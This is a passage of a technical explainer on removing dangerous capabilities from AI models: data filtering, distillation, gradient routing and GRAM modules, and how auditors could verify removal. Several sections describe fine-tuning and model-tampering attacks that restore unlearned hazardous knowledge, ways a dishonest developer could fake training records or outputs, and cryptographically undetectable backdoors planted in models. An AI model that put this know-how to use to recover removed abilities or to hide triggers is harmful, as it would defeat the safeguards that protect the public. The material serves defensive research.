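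The broader finding from relearning tests holds for networks that learn logical formulas, image classifiers, and language models with 3 to 9 billion weights. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in a 3-billion-weight model that had unlearned the faces of three celebrities. The leading commercial models are much larger, and these experiments do not show whether their size makes suppressed knowledge easier or harder to recover. A larger model may relearn the knowledge faster, but a reference model of the same size that never had it may also learn it faster.

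Most of these experiments measured knowledge of facts, names, faces or passages of text, because testers can divide it into separate items. A developer worried about misuse may care more about a skill, such as finding security flaws in programs. A few examples can restore a hidden skill in the password-locked models described earlier, but their makers had trained them to hide it. To test convincingly whether unlearning has removed a skill, researchers would need a reference model of similar general ability that had never learned it, and training such a large language model is expensive.

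## Training networks so that a capability can be removed

Unlearning is applied after training, when the unwanted ability already relies on weights that the network also uses for other tasks. Developers can avoid this overlap by keeping the relevant text out of training, or by confining what the model learns from it to a part they can later remove. They have to choose either option before training begins. If the model already exists, they can unlearn the ability and then train a new network to imitate the result, but this can take most of the compute of a second training run.

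### Keeping the text out of training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A program first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms and passed the rest to a small classifier, which judged whether they were hazardous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of those in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase.

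Filtering also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues still found no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, although they acknowledge that standard tests may miss some effects.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge of biological threats with a public four-option multiple-choice test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and on that version the filtered models scored no better than chance.

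The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

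Anthropic's filtering experiment gives weaker evidence. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and report a 33% reduction in harmful capability. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test where guessing scores 25%, so the 33% is the drop in the model's lead over guessing, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little of this capability to begin with, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what was lost.

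Their experiment also shows that a filter's test score can be misleading. The classifier that did best on sample documents needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so the researchers tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without a filter. A language model had written the sample documents, which may differ from real training text.

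Some companies already filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the data for its open-weights model to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how well this works. Filters may become more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from training data can shape a model's abilities at reasonable cost, even with imperfect labels.

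Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. To explain this, they hypothesise that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere.

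### Copying an unlearned model

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to copy an existing one (the teacher). This method gave the most protection against relearning in the earlier experiments with logical formulas, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost identical. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. All three models now behaved alike, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two.

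As in the two-weight network, the outputs matched but the weights differed. Unlearning can therefore make a model's outputs match a reference model's perfectly and still leave the ability easy to recover. The student with random starting weights could learn only from the teacher's outputs, which contained almost no Korean.

In practice, developers don't have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Worse teachers produced less robust students, as in an experiment that was meant to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After unlearning with RMU, the teacher scored 62% on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose. With MaxEnt, which trains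 the model to spread its predictions evenly over possible answers, the teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more robust.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It changes each weight as follows:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

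If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a random number of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212. A larger α destroys more of the old network, so the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

Those results come from small models and simple tasks. In a test with a model of about 2 billion weights and questions about biological and computer threats, UNDO lowered the model's score on a general exam by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced keeping and removing knowledge about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. The method makes most sense for companies that already distil large models into cheaper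 ones, because they would do most of the work anyway.

### Controlling which weights learn from which text

Gradient routing confines an ability to chosen weights by changing the training rule. In a simple version, the rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × slope

The mask depends on both the weight and the text. With the earlier weight of 0.5, slope of −8 and learning rate of 0.1, a mask of 1 raises the weight to 1.3 as before, and a mask of 0 leaves it at 0.5.

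*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In their largest test, the researchers chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and directed what a model with 0.7 billion weights learned from them to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.69 on biology text related to threats and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it on two of the biology documents. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original on the biology text but only 0.03 above on web text, so the lasting damage was mostly to biology, as intended.

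They also found that routing what a network learns from a few examples can send learning from related examples to the same place. In another model, they directed learning from the word "California" to one position in the network's internal list of numbers. That position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. This effect, which they call absorption, could make routing useful when developers can't label all the hazardous text.

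Shilov and colleagues developed a version that is less disruptive to the rest of the model. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, plus one of its 32 attention heads (the parts that pass information between words), and trained a model on Wikipedia with these rules:

| Label on the text | Weights used to make predictions | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | The reserved part |
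| None | All | All |
| Other subject | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |

After training, they set the reserved part to zero. The last rule prepares the rest of the model to work without it.

The researchers then fine-tuned several models on a mixture of biology and other articles until each matched an ordinary model's knowledge of biology. A model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps, while the routed model took 350. A model trained without articles labelled as biology took 325, and one trained without those or any medicine, chemistry and environmental articles took 350. The routed model also needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Its weaker general performance may explain part of its resistance to relearning. A filtered model of equal general quality relearned biology at about the same rate.

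Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the rest of the model learns from unlabelled text. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish so that its Spanish ability could be removed, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after removal the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This is equivalent to leaking less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through.

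### How GRAM stores abilities in modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several abilities at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each dual-use subject its own removable part of the network. Dual-use knowledge can help with both beneficial and harmful work. For example, virology helps people make vaccines but could also help someone make a weapon.

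Most language models are transformers, in which each layer contains an attention part and a block of neurons. GRAM keeps a large core block in every layer and adds a small module for each subject. The output of the combined block is

output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the list of numbers entering the block, E₁ is the core, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose the core contributes 3 to one number in the output, the virology module 2, and the cybersecurity module 1. That number is 5 with only the virology module on and 3 with both modules off.

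The table shows which parts of the network were updated on each kind of text batch in the main experiments. "Shared weights" means all weights outside the modules, including those in the core and the attention parts.

| Text in the batch | Active modules | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | None in 80% of batches, one chosen at random in the rest | Shared weights and any active module |
| Virology | Virology | The virology module always, and the shared weights half the time |
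| Unlabelled | All | Everything |

Turning on a random module during general training helps the shared weights work with or without modules. Letting the shared weights learn from some virology text improves performance when the module is on, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when the module is off. In the main experiments, the shared weights were frozen only about half the time while the model learned from dual-use text, though Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, simply describes them as frozen.

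### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the text and record how its loss on each subject falls. They then ask how early in training it reached the altered model's loss:

compute ratio = ordinary model's steps to reach the altered model's loss ÷ ordinary model's steps to reach its own final loss

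Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology text after s steps is 300/√s, so its final loss is 3. If the altered model's loss is 3.75, the ordinary model reached that level after (300/3.75)² = 6,400 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.64. Real learning curves are usually flatter, so a smaller difference in loss can give the same ratio.

Much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which any model learns from other text, so even a model trained on no virology papers will score well above zero. A ratio of 0.64 therefore does not mean that the model kept 64% of its knowledge of virology. The useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

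The smallest experiment shows this. The researchers trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories and treated four topics, including alien encounters, as the capabilities to control. The last column gives the ratio after brief fine-tuning on the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
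| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's score of 0.77 on the removed topics suggests that the removal worked, because a model that never read those topics scores 0.78. Fine-tuning undid almost all of MaxEnt's removal. The LoRA method trains a model on general text first and then adds a small set of extra weights for each topic. It had the lowest scores on removed topics but was also worse at general stories.

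The stories also show the difference. One prompt describes a character who hears a strange whirring sound outside his home. GRAM's continuation featured a small alien with big round eyes when the alien module was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

### Tests on larger models

The main test used models with 800 million weights. They trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

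GRAM roughly matched data filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It needed one training run to cover five combinations of abilities, while filtering needed five. This saving doesn't help a developer who needs only a single model without virology. That developer can filter the data once and avoid GRAM's extra complexity.

To test whether the abilities were really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens. They allowed up to 200 passes through this sample and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but most of MaxEnt's effect was reversed.

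LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test and are simpler to add, but GRAM did better when several abilities were on at once. Its virology performance stayed the same when the other three modules were on, whereas the LoRA model got worse in every category when all its adapters were on. With four independent modules, a single GRAM model can run in 16 configurations.

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened in larger models. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn specialised facts that general text does not teach. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained each method only once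 at 2 billion and 5 billion weights and changed part of the training procedure at 5 billion.

Anthropic concludes that getting around the protection took relatively more effort and resources as models grew. This conclusion depends on keeping the fine-tuning sample at 0.5 million tokens. That sample was about a fifth of the roughly 2.4 million tokens per subject that the smallest models were trained on, and about 0.2% of the amount for the largest models. The test shows that a fixed amount of data recovers a smaller share of what a larger model would have learned. It does not show that an attacker whose resources also grew would do worse, and Marosi and Antal found that missing skills became easier to teach as models improved.

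### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers removed half the labels. Filtering and the LoRA method then treated unlabelled virology papers as general text. With all modules off, a GRAM model with 400 million weights had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly lower than filtering's 0.99.

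Absorption is the likely explanation. Suppose the core and the virology module add their outputs, the correct total is 6, and the loss is ½(total − 6)². The slope of the loss with respect to either output is the total minus 6. If the module has learned to contribute 5 and the core contributes 0, the slope is −1. Without the module, it would be −6. An unlabelled virology paper therefore changes the core much less when a trained module already supplies most of the correct output.

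Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in their own models. Unlabelled text about the subject to be removed mostly changed the reserved weights. But both kinds of text produced updates of similar size in the remaining weights, so update size does not fully explain the effect. Roland and colleagues have not tested the explanation directly in GRAM.

The result makes GRAM more attractive for real training data, which nobody can label completely. But the experiment tested only one kind of labeling error. The researchers removed labels from half of the data, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in rare languages or with unusual vocabulary.

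### Switching a module off or leaving it out

With GRAM, "disabled" and "deleted" mean nearly what they mean in ordinary software. A company can disable the virology module by keeping it in memory and setting its switch to 0, or delete it by leaving its weights out of the copy it distributes, so that copy has no module to turn on.

Disabling a module protects against people who can only send prompts. Their text goes into the network, but the company's software sets the switch, so a prompt can't run the module. Disabling the module is a stronger barrier than refusal training, which leaves the knowledge active, but it doesn't protect against someone who steals the full set of weights.

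It also brings back the risks of feature flags. A wrong default or an incomplete check could turn the virology capability on for every customer, as when GitHub's flag failed to cover all of its new merge code. The mistake might be hard to notice because the model would keep working normally on everything else.

Leaving the module out is the better choice for a model with public weights, because anyone who obtains the distributed copy would have to teach it the subject again. This doesn't protect the original model or backups, where the company may still hold the module. Deleting the module also doesn't show that the ability is gone, because the shared weights may have learned some virology too. Only a relearning test that compares the model with one trained on data without virology can show how much remains.

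Switching modules off works better than deleting them for access control, which means giving each user only the abilities they are authorised to use. A company could turn virology on for a vetted vaccine laboratory and keep it off for everyone else, with the same shared weights serving both. If it deleted modules, it would need a separate copy of the model for each combination of modules. Roland and colleagues also found that they could turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Performance on the module's subject rose steadily with that number, while performance on general text stayed the same.

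### Objections and replies

Some harmful abilities depend on knowledge that developers want to keep. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons is general biology. If developers remove only text about weapons, the model may still know enough to work out the rest, but if they remove all of biology, the model becomes useless to biologists. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing can improve this trade-off but cannot avoid it.

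The Wikipedia experiment supports them. The routed model predicted text about medicine, chemistry and the environment better than the strictly filtered model did, but it predicted biology text worse than either filtered model. Cybersecurity may be harder to separate, because GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers while the shared weights were trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, so they do not show whether a model without the module could still find a security flaw by reading a program.

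A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer.

The researchers reply that someone who can find the right document can read it without the model's help. That reply is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that involves combining many papers or explaining them to a beginner. The researchers also suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by training a model without hazardous knowledge and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

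A well-resourced group could teach the model the ability again. Roland and colleagues say that their 0.5 million tokens represent a limited attacker and that more data would partly restore the ability even in a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text, but each of their attacks still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, because the public collection they used and its test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to build, which might stop an individual but probably not a government.

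No one has shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their models this training, and Roland and colleagues list its effect on GRAM as an open question. This training could undo some of the separation. For example, if developers trained the shared weights on answers that the model wrote with its virology module on, some of the virology knowledge might end up in those weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

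## Whether removal from a network can be verified

A company that removes an ability from a model may need to convince customers or regulators that the removal worked. It could mean any of four things by this, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed a stated procedure | Training records, cryptographic proofs or secure hardware | The procedure may not remove the ability |
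| The model is statistically like one trained without the data | A mathematical proof | The remaining data may teach the same ability |
| The ability does not return within a stated budget | Relearning tests and other attempts to restore it | A different method might succeed |
| The ability can never return | None | Someone could teach it to the model again |

The last claim is false for almost any model that people can train further, because even a reference model that never had the ability can learn it. A company can keep its weights private to stop outsiders from retraining the model, but that protection depends on the company's own security.

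### Certified removal

Certified removal is a precise version of the claim that a model is statistically like a reference model. Training is partly random, so retraining without certain data could produce many different models. A removal method is certified if, for every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(removal gives a model in T) ÷ P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε

Here P means probability, and ε measures how loose the guarantee is. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If 20% of retrained models would answer a certain question correctly, between 18.1% and 22.1% of the models produced by removal would too. If ε is 5, e^ε is about 148 and the guarantee is almost useless.

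The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model. If fine-tuning on 100 examples would restore an ability in 10% of retrained models, the same fine-tuning would restore it in at most about 11% of the others. But the guarantee applies to data, not abilities. Marosi and Antal's chess models quickly learned a skill even though their earlier training had included no examples of it, and a model with a perfect certificate could do the same.

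Removal is easiest to prove when the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is the average squared distance between w and the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The best weight is their average, 5. To delete the 9, a developer subtracts it from the total of 15 and divides the remaining 6 by 2. The result is 3, the same weight that retraining would give. With more complicated convex models, a single correction usually comes close to the retrained weights. Mathematicians can put a limit on the remaining error, and the developer adds enough random noise to hide it.

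If the bowl curves steeply enough everywhere, an auditor can also check the result without retraining:

distance from the retrained weight ≤ slope of the loss ÷ smallest curvature

After the deletion, the slope in this example is 2(w − 3) and the curvature is 2. If the slope at the released weight is 0.02, the weight is within 0.01 of the right answer.

A deep network's loss has many low points. In the two-weight network described earlier, the weights (2, 3), (3, 2) and (−2, −3) all give the correct output and a slope of zero, so an auditor can't use the slope to determine which of them retraining would have reached.

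Recent methods for deep networks avoid this problem by training the model further on the retained data and adding noise at each step. In a simplified version, each step halves a weight and adds a random number, typically about 1 in size. If the original and retrained weights start 8 apart, their averages differ by only 0.25 after five steps, which is hard to detect in the noise. The noise also disturbs knowledge that the developer wants to keep, so a strong guarantee may make the model much less useful.

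Even a valid proof may not cover the file that a company releases, because computers round numbers. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in services that delete records one after another. Suppose the exact total in the example is 6, but rounding errors have left 6.1 in the computer's memory. The weight 3.05 exactly solves the stored equation, 2w = 6.1, although retraining would give 3. Zhao and colleagues' method tracks how far the stored numbers may have drifted and approves a model only if it can prove that the model is close enough to the one retraining would produce. In their experiments, this prevented false approvals that checking only the stored equation had allowed.

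They also applied the method to a final layer attached to frozen representations from a language model with 3 billion weights. The certificate compares only the final layer with a retrained one, so anything the frozen part had learned from the deleted data would remain.

### Comparing unlearned networks with retrained ones

Without a proof, researchers can compare an unlearned network directly with a retrained one. Cheng and Amiri did this in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026), using linear mode connectivity, the test of blended weights described earlier. With every unlearning method tested except NPO, scores for forgetting did not change smoothly between the two networks, even when both were about equally useful. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most methods reach acceptable scores through different internal mechanisms from those that retraining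 produces.

That is evidence that these models differ from reference models, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there. Two properly retrained networks can also fail the test, just as the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) did in the earlier example. Comparing several retrained networks with one another would show how much difference to expect by chance.

The study also gives reasons to distrust single scores. Along one path between two models unlearned with RMU, scores for forgotten and retained knowledge barely changed, but a measure of whether outsiders could tell what data the model had been trained on swung between −100 and 100, where 0 is best. In other tests, as the researchers moved gradually from the original weights to the unlearned ones, the models stopped repeating the text they were meant to forget word for word before they lost the knowledge in it. A model could therefore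 pass a test for copied passages while it still had that knowledge.

### What a training record can prove

A training record lists the batch of examples used at each step and the weights that resulted. An auditor can rerun a step and check that it gives the recorded weights. It might seem that a record with no deleted data in it would prove that the model never used that data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that it would not:

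1. A training step depends only on the average slope over the batch.
2. Different batches can have almost the same average slope. For example, slopes of −8 and 2 average −3, and so do slopes of −5 and −1.
3. A dishonest company could therefore replace every batch that contains deleted data with one that does not, and leave the recorded weights unchanged.
4. So the same weights, with a plausible record, can arise with or without the deleted data.

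"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's weights nor its training record can prove unlearning. A company can only show that it ran a suitable algorithm, and that requires outside scrutiny. The same is true of certified removal, because an auditor still has to confirm that the company used the certified method.

The argument is about a model's history, not its abilities. Two networks with identical weights have the same abilities however they were trained, so a relearning test gives the same result for both. The argument is also stronger for single records than for whole subjects, because the proof that matching batches almost always exist assumes very large batches and two datasets from the same source. One photograph of a cat can often replace another, but finding cooking recipes that would change a network in the same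 way as virology papers is probably much harder.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that auditors can detect the known ways of replacing batches. Rerunning a training step rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Suliman and colleagues measured these differences in several kinds of network and found that replacing batches often caused errors several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who allowed only for the ordinary differences would notice such errors.

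They also discuss the stricter position of Baluta and colleagues, that an auditor with the original hardware and software should accept no error. Auditors often don't have the original equipment. To pass this test, a company would need a replacement batch with exactly the same effect. Infinitely many may exist in theory, but most would contain impossible values, such as negative brightness in an image. Suliman and colleagues suspect that no computer could find a valid one in a reasonable time, though they have not proved it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) instead analyses how likely randomly drawn data is to reproduce a step within the auditor's tolerance.

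Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a separate argument in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that these replies do not answer. An auditor normally checks that every training step is reproducible and that no batch contains deleted data, but not how the company chose its batches. A company could retrain from scratch without the deleted data but favour retained examples that have a similar effect. Its record would be true and every step would reproduce exactly, yet the model would keep information it might have lost if the company had chosen batches at random.

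Zhang and colleagues found that this also defeats a test that data owners can run themselves. The owners plant marked examples in their data before training, ask the company to delete them, and check whether the model still responds to the marks.

The result applies only to companies that claim to have retrained from scratch, and it does not show that honest retraining fails. It also depends on retained examples that resemble the deleted ones, and there may be none if the company has removed a whole subject. An auditor could remove much of the company's freedom by supplying the random numbers that set the order of the data.

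Secure hardware can provide stronger evidence of which program a company ran, and cryptographic proofs can show that a computation followed stated rules. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince an auditor without revealing private data, and is designed to resist attempts to fake the procedure by replacing training batches. But proof that a company ran an unlearning program correctly does not show that the program removes anything. If the company correctly ran gradient ascent, the ability might still return after a little fine-tuning.

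### Looking inside the model

Testers can also examine the finished model, but its answers alone are weak evidence of removal if its owner is dishonest. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies offering unlearning are honest. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a company can make a model's answers look right without changing the internal processing that produced the original ones. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, such models passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

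Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the network's internal activity before and after unlearning. They measure four things:

- which units are active
- how far each image's internal list of numbers has moved
- whether it still has the same neighbours
- how typical it looks among similar images

They then compare the changes for forgotten images with those for retained ones. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times and repeat the calculation. At least two of the four measures must show a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

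The method was right in 98.9% of cases for requests to forget a whole class and 94.9% for requests to forget individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. The auditor needs access to the network's internal activity but not its weights, and must trust the system to report that activity accurately.

This is good evidence that something inside the network has changed, but not that the knowledge is gone. RMU is designed to change a model's internal activity too, and fine-tuning often restores the knowledge RMU hid.

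### Tests that alter the model

Testers can check whether knowledge would return by changing the model. Prompting can show that a model still has an ability, but when prompts fail, a better one might still work. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompting with tests that alter a model's weights or internal activity. They used eight methods to make a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights unlearn hazardous biology. They saved the model at eight stages under each method and added one published model, for a total of 65.

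They then tried 11 ways of recovering the knowledge, five of which used only prompts. The table gives results for the original model and five of the unlearning methods, on a test where guessing scores 25%.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that altered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
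| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The difference is clearest for representation rerouting, where prompts recovered 2 percentage points and altering the model recovered 40. A company that tested only with prompts would have thought the removal almost perfect. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but the resulting model often could not write fluently.

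Che and colleagues report that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. They did not compare the results with a reference model, so fine-tuning may have taught the models some of the biology from scratch. That is unlikely to explain most of the recovery, because 16 steps is very little training. The filtered models described earlier, which were never trained on the hazardous text, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, although that experiment used different models and data.

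These tests are also useful for models with private weights. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did, so a company can use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success, so a few well-chosen tests may predict how a model would respond to others, at least similar ones.

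### What 300 failed attempts can show

Suppose a company defines a collection of possible attempts to restore an ability, picks 300 of them at random, and finds that none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be

(1 − p)^300

When p is 1%, this probability is 4.9%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no successes.

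A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. If the true rate is 0.5%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts of the same kind has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The result also covers only the kind of attempt in the company's collection. Testing 300 prompts sets no limit on what fine-tuning could do, and testing 300 fine-tuning runs with 100 examples each sets no limit on what runs with 10,000 examples could do. The attempts must also be independent, because 300 rewordings of one prompt may all fail for the same reason. Finally, an attacker looks for the method most likely to work rather than choosing one at random.

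### Hidden triggers and cryptography

Random trials are least useful for finding a trigger that someone has hidden on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some triggers are practically impossible to detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company is dishonest and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly.

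The argument relies on digital signatures, codes that are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a key. If the trigger responds only to a valid signature, finding a working input by testing the model is at least as hard as forging a signature.

This version hides the trigger from people who can only submit applications, but someone who examined the model might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe triggers that stay hidden from a tester who has all the weights and training data. The company plants these by tampering with the random numbers used in an otherwise normal training procedure. They proved this stronger result for two simple kinds of model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for computers to solve.

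If the assumptions hold, these results mean that no practical test can rule out such triggers in every possible model from an untrusted supplier. They do not show that ordinary training produces such triggers, or that the stronger version works in large language models. They concern sabotage, and provide little evidence about cases where an honest developer's unlearning failed.

A customer can get around the problem by supplying the random numbers used in training and verifying the training instead of the finished model. But proving that the training was done honestly takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the customer has to know which training procedure to ask for.

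*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* by Kaneko (2026) shows that such secrecy is impossible when an attacker teaches a model the trigger only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker can install only a trigger rule that the model can learn through ordinary training, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use the same training to reconstruct that rule.

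Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the rule was a problem that cryptographers consider hard to learn, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger and may have none. The result also doesn't cover triggers planted through the weights or the random numbers, as in the 2022 paper.

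It may also be possible to remove a trigger without finding it, just as washing your hands removes germs you cannot see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 100, and you want 7 + 5. Instead of asking directly, you pick a random number, such as 30, and ask for three other results:

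7 + 30 = 37

5 − 30 = 75

37 + 75 = 12

The final answer is right if all three steps are right, which happens at least 55% of the time. If you repeat this with many random numbers and take the most common answer, you will almost certainly get 12, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for trained models, but only when the correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. A language model's answers are unlikely to be close to such functions. The method also works by correcting wrong answers, so it would not remove a hazardous ability, which consists of giving correct ones. The researchers call their work preliminary, and they discuss other research showing that this kind of defence is possible in some settings but not others.

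### Records of filtering and hashes of weights

A company that filters its training data can plan for an audit before training starts. It could publish cryptographic hashes of the filtered text, the filter program and the starting weights, then save the weights regularly during training. An auditor could later run the filter on the same text, rerun a sample of the training steps, and confirm that the record leads to the final model.

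The auditor should also check the starting weights, because a company could begin with a network already trained on the forbidden subject. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) points out that genuine starting weights often come from a known random distribution, so statistical tests can detect false ones.

If 1% of the recorded steps are false, rerunning 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of including at least one false step. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the chance is 0.3%, but the model would probably learn little about a new subject from so few steps.

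Even a complete and accurate record proves only that the training text passed the filter. The filter may have missed some hazardous documents, and the model may have learned part of the ability from related text. The company still needs relearning tests to support any claim about what the model can do.

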